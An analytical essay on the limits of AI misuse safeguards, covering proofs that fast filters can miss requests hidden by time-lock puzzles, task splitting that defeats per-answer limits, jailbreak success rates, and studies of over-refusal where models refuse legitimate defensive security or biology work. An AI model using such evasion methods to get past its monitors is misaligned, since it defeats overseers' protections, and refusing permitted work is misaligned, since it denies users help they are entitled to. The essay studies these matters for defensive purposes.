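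| Questions per user | Leakage allowed per answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 1% |

If the safe replies are useless, the model keeps only a fraction *t* of its usefulness. If a provider applied this mechanism to all traffic at 500 questions per user, the model would not answer 99 percent of questions, even on harmless topics such as gardening. The mechanism is almost purely content-agnostic because it withholds answers at random and never judges a request. Someone has to consider harm only when deciding which facts are forbidden and calculating *t*.

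A mechanism that withheld information more selectively would do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism of this kind involves a trade-off. An honest user can learn at most *ε* plus two other quantities from an answer. One is how uncertain the user's question would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful question. The other is how much the reply reveals about permitted conclusions. A toxicologist and a poisoner may want nearly the same facts, in which case a strict limit on what the poisoner can learn also limits the toxicologist. A gardener's questions have little to do with the poisoner's, so the bound leaves plenty of room to answer them.

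Nobody knows how to calculate the worst-case leakage of a real model, because that would mean checking every possible question and every kind of attacker. The formula gives only an upper limit, and actual leakage may be far lower. For example, a repeated question that gets the same answer leaks nothing new. The framework is most useful for showing that a limit on what each answer leaks is not a limit on what each user can learn. In the same paper's experiments, split questions also drew more information from a filtered model than a standard jailbreak did.

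### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, approach the problem through cryptography. They start from the fact that a filter usually has much less computing power than the model behind it. Providers prefer smaller filters because one as large as the model would add a lot of cost and delay.

Ball and colleagues' proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are sealed messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. Adding more computers doesn't open them faster. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have plausible candidates. If a message takes longer to open than the filter is able to run, the filter can't read it, but a more powerful model can. The proof shows that a harmful request can be hidden this way inside a prompt that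 looks completely ordinary.

The order of the claims in the theorem is crucial:

- For every sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts,
- there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones.

The theorem therefore establishes that some models can't be protected by a fast filter, but it doesn't establish this for every model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that the result applies to any system that relies on filters.

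Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived, since they design it to open hidden messages and act on them. But they can build such a model from any ordinary one, and the two behave identically on nearly all ordinary prompts. A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), explains why this is enough for their argument. A regulator without access to a model's internals might not be able to tell from ordinary test prompts which kind of model it is, and so needs a filter that works for every model. They conclude that auditors should have access to the internals. The argument is weaker for a developer who trained the model and can inspect it. However, a model that readily follows decoding instructions may behave somewhat like the contrived one even if nobody designed it to.

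The theorem also sets a demanding standard for "much faster." If opening the message takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*c*, for some *c* between 0 and 1. If *c* were one half and *t* were a trillion, the filter would be limited to roughly a million steps. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a harm classifier from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. This size gap makes the theorem relevant, but doesn't guarantee that it covers a filter a tenth or even a hundredth the size of its model.

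Their result on filtering answers holds even for filters that run longer than the model. They prove that for every model, there exist another model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This kind of harm shows only in the long run. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They also note that an answer filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about subtle advice from very capable systems, but it has little bearing on a filter that looks for a weapons recipe in plain English.

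From these results, the 2025 paper concludes that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment." It criticizes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to have a trustworthy AI system without goals of its own check the actions of a less trustworthy one. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if the checker has to be just as capable. One possible reason is cost, since a provider can run an expensive checker on only the small share of traffic that looks suspicious, as Anthropic does with its full classifier. The theorem on prompts allows this, because it doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. The abstract of the 2026 version omits the claim about judgment and concludes only that filters without access to a model's internals can't ensure safety.

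### What the proofs mean for each kind of defense

A perplexity filter can enforce its own rule without error, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit it, but that rule doesn't test for harm. A content-agnostic defense leaves that undecidable question to the model, which is also an algorithm and so can't judge every program correctly.

The theorem on hidden prompts applies to perplexity filters, because no fast filter can tell those prompts from ordinary ones. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for defenses that rewrite prompts. It is based on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as a model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can too, so light paraphrasing or a few random character changes may not remove it. The theorem covers only edits that the watermark survives, and no known watermark survives every edit, so heavier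 rewriting might still destroy the hidden request. It would also do more damage to ordinary prompts.

Content-agnostic defenses can do nothing about a harmful task that a user has divided into permitted parts. Each request is plainly worded, so there is no adversarial text to remove, and a well-trained model has good reason to answer it.

Content-aware defenses have more ways to respond. A classifier can read the question along with the answer, so the theorem on coded answers doesn't apply to it. It can also use the model's internals, as Anthropic's linear probe does. If the model decodes a hidden request, traces of that request may appear in its activations. The theorems of Ball and colleagues don't apply to such a probe, because they concern filters outside the model. Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods of this kind because internal signals are only a proxy for what a text contains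 and can't support a guarantee, but a proxy can still catch most attacks. For divided tasks, however, even a perfect classifier of single exchanges lacks the evidence it needs, because that evidence is in the user's other requests.

### Raising the attacker's cost and limiting the damage

The usual reply to these proofs is that defenders don't need perfection. Every lock can be picked, and locks still prevent most burglaries. Amer and colleagues give a formula that helps to test this reply. If a share *α* of uses come from attackers, an attacker succeeds with probability *σ*, and each success does at least *λ* in damage, then the expected loss per use is at least

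*α* · *σ* · *λ*

If one use in a million is by an attacker who has a 10 percent chance of success and would cause $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is at least $100 per use. The formula doesn't include a filter's average accuracy on ordinary traffic, so a very low error rate there doesn't show that the risk from rare, catastrophic misuse is low. The same chance of success might be acceptable for minor harms.

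Defenders can reduce *σ* by making successful attacks harder to find. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this approach in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The paper adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no fixed set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof shows only that a checker can't verify certain true statements about forbidden prompts, namely that no program below a certain length could produce them. A filter can block a prompt without verifying such statements, and it can perfectly enforce a simple ban on listed phrases.

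The practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. In June 2026, NIST summarized that advice: defenders should have their own testers constantly search for new attacks, update safeguards continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts it concerns. Actual attacks can keep getting harder even if an impossibility theorem of this kind always holds.

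Access controls can lower *α* by reserving the riskiest abilities for users the provider has checked. A developer can lower *λ* by limiting what the model learns, because a model can't repeat a dangerous fact it never learned, however clever the prompt. Quanta Magazine describes retraining on carefully chosen data as challenging at best, since modern models learn from nearly the whole internet. A capable model might also infer a missing fact from others it did learn.

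A provider can also limit what the model can do. Although no filter can decide from a program's text whether it will ever take a harmful action, Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can watch the program run and stop it just before it takes one. The monitor makes no mistakes if someone has listed the harmful actions and it can observe and block every action. This guarantee applies to an AI agent that sends payments or deletes files, but it offers no protection when a person takes the harmful step after reading the answer.

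Where no exact guarantee is possible, Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to write rules that state what error rate they tolerate, under what kind of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. They advise against demanding that a system never produce some kind of harmful content. They add that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning or remedy that someone needed.

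## What the model does with a plain harmful request

The theorems on filters describe worst cases. Even in ordinary cases, a defense that removes adversarial text is limited by how often the model complies with plain harmful requests.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the model. Let *s* be the share of attacks whose packaging survives the defense, *a* the attack success rate with the packaging in place, and *b* the bare-request compliance rate. Then

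defended success = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*

Perfect removal makes *s* zero and leaves a success rate of *b*. Better removal can't push it any lower. With no defense at all the rate is *a*, so the defense reduces it by

(1 − *s*) · (*a* − *b*)

The defense determines 1 − *s*, and the model determines *a* − *b*, which is how much more often it complies with a packaged request than with a plain one. Because the formula multiplies the two, we can't divide the improvement into a share due to the defense and a share due to the model. If either quantity is zero, there is no improvement.

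The formula assumes that any packaging that survives the defense works as well as it did before, and that the defense passes the request on intact and never refuses anything itself. These assumptions fail in some published experiments.

### Paraphrasing on three models

Jain and colleagues published all the rates the formula needs. Their models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because they ran the same defense in front of three models with very different refusal training.

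| Model | With suffix (*a*) | Suffix, then paraphrase | Plain request (*b*) | Implied *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% | about 3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% | no possible value |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *s*. For Guanaco, *s* is (0.33 − 0.31) / (0.96 − 0.31), or about 0.03. This estimate is rough because it depends on a difference of two out of about 100 test prompts. Paraphrasing disabled nearly every suffix on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but a third of the attacks on Guanaco still succeeded, compared with one in 20 on Vicuna, because Guanaco answers far more plain requests.

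Alpaca's result doesn't fit the formula. Any mixture of 96 and 95 percent must lie between them, but the measured rate was 88 percent. Jain and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT occasionally refusing to paraphrase, so that Alpaca received an apology instead of the request.

If ChatGPT refused a share *r* of the prompts and removed every suffix from the others, then (1 − *r*) · 0.95 = 0.88, so *r* is about 7 percent. Removing the suffix could gain only one point on Alpaca, so nearly all of the measured gain came from ChatGPT's judgment of content.

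The same refusals probably made the defense look more effective on the other models too. If ChatGPT also refused 7 percent of the prompts meant for Guanaco, the paraphrases that did reach Guanaco succeeded about 36 percent of the time, and *s* rises from 3 to about 7 percent. Jain and colleagues regard the refusals as a possible second benefit of paraphrasing, because an attacker also has to get past the paraphraser's training. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a safe product, but measuring the effect of rewording alone requires a paraphraser that rewords every prompt.

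### Defenses that raise compliance

Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens, so we can no longer assume that the request arrives undamaged. When Jain and colleagues skipped 40 percent of the tokenizer's merges, Vicuna's compliance with plain requests rose from 6 to 11 percent and Guanaco's from 31 to 33 percent. They checked the answers by hand and found them coherent, so the increase was not only due to a crude judge mistaking garbled text for compliance. In such cases *b* has to be the compliance rate for plain requests after the defense has altered them.

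With that correction, the formula separates two results that look identical. Retokenization brought the success rate of suffix attacks to 52 percent on both Vicuna and Guanaco. The implied *s* is about 60 percent on Vicuna, so most suffixes still worked, and about 31 percent on Guanaco, so most failed, but Guanaco answered a third of the requests anyway. Better suffix removal would help Vicuna a great deal. Improving Guanaco also requires better refusal training, and Jain and colleagues suggest including retokenized text in training so that models learn to refuse it.

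Packaging can also make a model less likely to comply. Falcon answered 78 percent of plain requests but 70 percent of those with a suffix, which Jain and colleagues had optimized against Vicuna and Guanaco. The retokenization defense disrupted the suffix and brought the rate back up to 78 percent.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In thinking mode, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent of plain harmful requests, but 2 percent when xAI added jailbreak text to the user's message. Without thinking, the rates were 5 percent and zero. A defense that perfectly removed the jailbreak text would therefore have raised the success rate of these attacks in thinking mode from 2 to 7 percent. xAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the model had learned to treat familiar jailbreak wording as a sign of bad intent. If so, removing the wording also removes useful evidence.

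An attacker who notices that the packaging doesn't help can leave it out, so the bare-request rate matters even for a system with no removal defense.

### What a majority vote does to a plain request

SmoothLLM's majority vote might seem to escape this limit, because if the model usually refuses a request, an occasional answer should lose the vote.

Suppose SmoothLLM votes over ten copies of a request, and the model answers each one harmfully with probability 0.3. By the binomial formula, a majority of the answers are harmful about 4.7 percent of the time, well below the bare-request compliance rate *b* of 30 percent. But a 30 percent compliance rate can arise in other ways, and the vote then has quite different effects.

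| How the model behaves | Single try | Vote over ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every request 30% of the time | 30% | 4.7% |
| Always answers 30% of requests and never the others | 30% | 30% |
| Answers a third of requests 90% of the time and never the others | 30% | 33% |

The vote improves on *b* only when the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses the same request. With ten copies, the vote lowers the success rate for requests the model answers less than about 58 percent of the time and raises it for those it answers more often, except those it always answers.

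Compliance seems to be partly random. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 answered none of the plain requests on a single try but half of them within 100 tries. The second figure was about 42 percent in an informal check by hand. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They call this a hypothesis because some outputs were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, and more samples give a judge more chances to make a mistake.

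If the hypothesis is right, voting should be very effective against this kind of compliance. If a model answers a request once in 100 tries, a vote among ten altered copies would produce a harmful majority only about once in five billion votes, assuming that altering the copies doesn't make the model more compliant. The protection is much weaker for a request that the model answers 30 percent of the time. An attacker who sends that request 20 times has a 62 percent chance of getting a harmful majority at least once.

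A developer could also require more than a simple majority. SmoothLLM has an adjustable margin, which Robey and colleagues normally set at one half. At 0.9, the system would return an answer only if the model answered all ten copies. A harmful request that the model answers 90 percent of the time would then succeed in 35 percent of votes (0.9^10) instead of 99.8 percent.

But a stricter margin would also block some harmless questions. If the model answers each altered copy of a harmless question 98 percent of the time, the same rule would refuse that question 18 percent of the time. A harmful request that the model always answers would still succeed at any margin.

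### How often recent models comply

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven commercial models newer than Vicuna. Each model was given 50 harmful biosecurity questions, first directly and then through several kinds of attack. The table shows the direct rate and the highest rate among four jailbreaks.

| Model | Direct question | Strongest jailbreak | Difference |
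|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 17.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 43.7 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.3 points |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 25.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 28.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 24.0 points |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 8.4 points |

If a defense removed the packaging from 97 percent of these jailbreaks, which is optimistic for jailbreaks written in fluent text, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 1.8 percent on GPT-5 and 78 percent on o3-mini. A company that tested the defense on only one of these models might conclude that it had nearly solved the problem or that the defense was worthless, depending on which model it used.

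These percentages only approximate compliance rates, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model scores only when it picks the right answer. A model that answers every question and gets a third right would score the same as one that refuses two thirds and gets the rest right. Brown and colleagues also kept only questions that a Claude model (3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet) had refused, which partly explains the Claude models' low direct scores. Each attack could call the target model up to 12 times per question, so some of the difference between the columns may come from extra tries rather than packaging.

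The figure for o3 is doubtful for another reason. Brown and colleagues write that o3 refuses over 90 percent of the questions, but a model that did so could not get 31.3 percent of them right. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. None of these problems is large enough to explain the difference between GPT-5 and o3-mini.

Developers' own tests mostly give much lower rates, but each company uses its own requests. Without standing instructions, the Claude models that Anthropic compared with Fable 5.1 gave responses marked as harmful to about 3 to 4 percent of plain harmful requests. With the consumer site's instructions, the rates were about 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Anthropic tested four models both with and without those instructions, and the rate was 2.5 to 11 times as high without them. A developer can therefore lower *b* substantially with a page of text, without adding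 a classifier or retraining the model.

It is debatable whether all of these responses should count as compliance. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mainly on questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use, and a health worker might defend some of them, but the graders marked them as harmful because of the procedural detail.

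Changes in the tests also make it hard to track a company's progress. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier release, reports a score of 99.78 percent on the test of harmful requests Anthropic used then. It calls the test saturated, meaning models had almost no room left to improve. Anthropic has since updated its tests, so later, lower scores don't show that its models became less safe.

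OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* likewise reports near-perfect results on the company's standard test of forbidden requests. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* explains that the replacement test consists of conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and that its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A developer estimating the effect of a removal defense should measure *b* on the same requests it uses for the attacks.

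The measured compliance rate also depends on the judge. On one set of 50 plain requests, Nguyen and colleagues measured Vicuna's compliance at 30 percent with a list of refusal phrases, 4 percent with a trained classifier and 24 percent with a language model as judge. Translating the requests into rarely used languages reduced the language model's figure to 6 percent, so here too the packaging seems to have made the attack less effective.

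In the tests by Timm and colleagues, Fable 5's service blocked every request, but the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are evidence about the model itself. Gemini's service blocked nearly all requests about biological weapons before the model generated any text. It blocked none of the 216 requests about explosives, nuclear and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, yet only one of those got a harmful answer in ten tries, so the model itself evidently refused nearly all of them.

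Timm and colleagues asked the models to label the requests as harmful or safe, and the models labeled almost all of them harmful, so the requests were easy to recognize as harmful. Grok 4.5 still answered 15 requests, seven of them about nuclear and radiological weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that an earlier version refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. That evaluation used different requests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

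Gemini 3.1 Pro would benefit greatly from a defense that could remove the packaging. Timm and colleagues had experts assemble 500 jailbreaks, and 231 of them succeeded against Gemini on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one subject. Because *a* is that high and *b* is close to zero, perfect removal would stop almost every attack. But many of the jailbreaks hide the request inside a document or a story, which existing tools seldom remove, so *s* would probably be high.

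Developers can also reduce *a* directly by training the model to refuse packaged requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At most 8.5 percent of those attacks could have succeeded against Astra, which leaves far fewer for a removal defense to prevent.

### Models that rarely refuse

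Some models still answer a large share of plain harmful requests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested seven models, and Mistral-7B accounted for nearly all of the successes with direct requests. It gave at least a partial answer to 46 percent of these requests, while none of the other models exceeded 4 percent. Most of Mistral's answers were only partly harmful, though. Across all prompt types in the study, the judge rated 8.8 percent of Mistral's responses as fully harmful.

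Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing. As Jain and colleagues point out, such a person has no need for adversarial text. After retraining, *a* and *b* are both close to 1, so the formula gives a success rate close to 1 for every value of *s*.

A high compliance rate doesn't always mean useful help. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models that complied with harmful requests at a high rate after reinforcement learning had removed their refusals. They also pretended to carry out requests beyond their abilities, and they nearly always made up facts when asked about things that don't exist. Further training greatly reduced the pretense but left most of the harmful compliance.

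A company that offers such a model to the public gains far more from a classifier than from a removal defense. If the model answers everything and a classifier catches 95 percent of plain harmful requests, 5 percent succeed. Neither defense works against someone who runs the model on a private computer, because that person can switch both off.

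## Requests that serve both harmful and legitimate purposes

A bare-request compliance rate is meaningful only if someone can say which requests are harmful. Nobody can be sure whether a dual-use request is harmful, because the same answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A system that judges such a request without other context has to infer the sender's purpose from the text.

Requests that serve both harmful and legitimate purposes are common in security testing, toxicology and laboratory biology. A person who asks a model to search a company's code for known weaknesses may plan to fix them or may have stolen the code. Anthropic's example from toxicology is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect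 against.

### When there is no packaging

A plainly worded dual-use request has no packaging, so even a perfect removal defense gains nothing.

Such a request may still come with context. For example, a hospital pharmacist who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous might first describe a patient who has just taken too much. A compressor that keeps only the question deletes that description, which was the only sign of a legitimate purpose. True context and a jailbreak's cover story have the same form, a few sentences about who is asking and why, so a tool that looks only at form can't keep one and discard the other. SecurityLingua keeps the context by passing on the original message along with its summary, but the target model then has to determine whether the context is true.

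### What a stated purpose is worth

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to collect passwords from cloud storage and then erase the access logs. The requests differ only in their opening lines, yet three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Deleting the opening lines would have made the models' decisions consistent, but it wouldn't have shown which decision was right.

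A model can't check users' stated purposes, so it is easy to deceive if it relies on them. But treating those statements as suspicious penalizes honest users, and there is some evidence that this has happened.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending computer systems in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers 12.2 percent of the time. The rate was 21.8 percent when the student mentioned being authorized to do the work and 11.6 percent otherwise. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks.

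Students may also have mentioned their authorization mainly when they wanted something sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues reworded the prompts to remove the claim, and the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. That suggests the claim itself raised the rate somewhat, but the sample is small, since the published rates imply that only about 140 prompts contained such a claim.

The models seem to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to attacks. Words such as "exploit" and claims of authorization predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models refused most often on system hardening (43.8 percent), which means making a computer harder to attack, and on malware analysis (34.3 percent), both of which require defenders to discuss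 attacks.

The content of a request carries some information about its purpose. Linder and colleagues had security experts rate requests while ignoring any stated intention. The experts considered how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contained, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Legitimate users routinely search code for weaknesses, but they rarely need to search for passwords and then erase the logs, so the latter request looks suspicious whatever purpose the user states.

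On the first of these ratings, searching for weaknesses contributes little to an attack. Writing a working exploit for each weakness contributes much more, and finding targets and attacking them completes nearly the whole attack. Linder and colleagues leave each organization to set its own limit. Their method can support a reasonable policy without establishing what any particular user intends.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

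Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who send a certain question means harm, and a classifier is 20 times as likely to flag a malicious sender as a legitimate one. Both numbers are invented, and the second is generous to the classifier. Identical words can't be used to tell senders apart, so the classifier has to rely on differences in phrasing or context, which a careful attacker can imitate.

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged sender is malicious:

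(1 / 9,999) · 20 ≈ 1 / 500

A flagged user is therefore malicious about 0.2 percent of the time, and the classifier flags about 500 legitimate users for each malicious one. If it flags 20 percent of malicious senders and 1 percent of legitimate ones, a million senders divide as follows:

| Sender | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 80 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 |

For a flag to be right half the time, malicious senders would have to be about 10,000 times as likely as legitimate senders to trigger it. A classifier might reach that ratio on requests that openly ask for help with murder, because hardly anyone sends those for a good reason, but it is unlikely to reach it on ordinary toxicology questions.

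Blocking can still be the right decision when 99.8 percent of the people it affects are innocent. Let *p* be the probability that a sender is malicious, *D* the expected damage from answering a malicious sender, and *c* the cost of turning away a legitimate one. Blocking prevents more harm than it causes when

*p* · *D* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

If each mistaken refusal costs a legitimate user $10 worth of time, blocking the flagged senders is worthwhile once *D* exceeds about $5,000. Unflagged senders are malicious much less often, so blocking them too is worthwhile only if *D* exceeds about $124,000.

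The provider should answer everyone if a question might help someone deface a small website, with an expected damage of $1,000. At $50,000, it should block only the flagged users. If an answer about a biological weapon gives a malicious sender a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, *D* is $1 million, and the provider should block everyone who asks. A classifier then only needs to recognize the subject, not the sender's intent. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

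The result depends heavily on guesses about *D* and *c*. *D* should include only the damage that the answer adds, so it is small for facts found in any textbook. A cost *c* of $10 is far too low for a hospital whose security team needs help during an attack.

### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Two widely used tests measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but sound dangerous, and OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts of a similar kind. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both on 21 open models, most of them a year or more old. These are some of their OR-Bench results:

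| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). OR-Bench had earlier found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The newer result suggests that a developer can often reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Qwen, for example, had low rates of both. The second column is less certain than the first because the two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges disagreed much more about unsafe answers than about refusals.

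Many of these mistakes come from misreading the prompt. In one OR-Bench example, Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". A model that interprets such a prompt more accurately can answer it safely. With a dual-use request, even a correct reading of every word may not reveal what the sender intends.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dual-use problem more directly, using 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set describes the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Across 19 models, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent.

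Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on the most hazardous proteins minus its refusal rate on human proteins. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts, so it presumably refused more of the harmless prompts than they did.

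A model earns a higher score by refusing the hazardous prompts, but those prompts also describe legitimate research. Some are requests for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin, which could be a first step toward an antidote. A high score therefore shows that a model distinguishes dangerous subjects from safe ones, but not that it can tell which researchers are dangerous.

The models did much better when the request itself revealed a harmful aim. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive context. Eight models, including all four Claude models and GPT-5.5, refused at least 95 percent of the time, but Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 tries.

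Weidener and colleagues also varied the standing instructions on a sample of 36 research prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other models changed by 27 to 87 points. The researchers suspect that a system around the Claude models makes most of the refusals, because nearly all the refusals gave the same reason. For the other three models, whether a biologist gets an answer can depend on how the instructions describe the assistant's role.

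Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, a leading dataset of hazardous knowledge. They describe questions in such datasets as mostly adjacent to misuse, and answering them doesn't break any provider's rules. A microbiology student could have good reason to ask many of them, so the high answer rate isn't necessarily a failure of safety training.

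Brown and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be more dangerous. The safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 (about 30 percent) of the 4,042 rewritten questions that several capable models answered in the same way. Most of these questions still did not look harmful enough for the models to refuse.

### Limiting the detail of an answer

A developer can avoid guessing who is asking by giving everyone an answer that would be safe for anyone to have. OpenAI adopted this approach with GPT-5 in August 2025 and calls it safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the motivation with two prompts that ask for the same technical figures about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded only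 slightly more suspicious.

In safe-completion training, one model scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* · *s*

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. Suppose a detailed answer to a toxicology question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that refers the user to professional guidance might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it.

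OpenAI also changed the rule behind the safety score, which now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm rather than on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. A user's stated purpose still matters in one case, when the user announces a plan to hurt people. The model should then refuse even general information it would give to others.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and showed their answers to human reviewers. The reviewers rated 87 percent of the refusal model's answers safe and 90 percent of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. Automated graders also compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. They found GPT-5 safer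 by 9 percentage points on the dual-use prompts, although those two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. Among its unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent for o3.

A model can improve its helpfulness score without giving users what they asked for, because the automated graders gave a bare refusal 1 and general safety advice 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Professionals may also get less help. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the fireworks prompt, it withheld the figures and recommended the manufacturers' data sheets. It treats the licensed technician and the bomb maker alike, which is more consistent than o3's approach but less useful to the technician.

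### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic uses a different compromise for its strongest public models. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers it and the system tells the user. Everyday questions still get a competent reply, which lowers the cost *c* of a false alarm. If that cost falls from $10 to $1, intervening against flagged users becomes worthwhile at $500 of prevented damage instead of $5,000. The weaker model may still give an attacker some help, so the switch also prevents less damage than a refusal would.

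According to Anthropic, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. But legitimate users soon complained, and Silicon Canals reported that the system was sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to a weaker model. In the 2026 Axios report *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer such cases over time.

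Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced language models, and at first users couldn't see when those restrictions applied. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized and made the restrictions visible, but warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on which requests are dangerous. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the model had done routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique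 more than 99 percent of the time, and it acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

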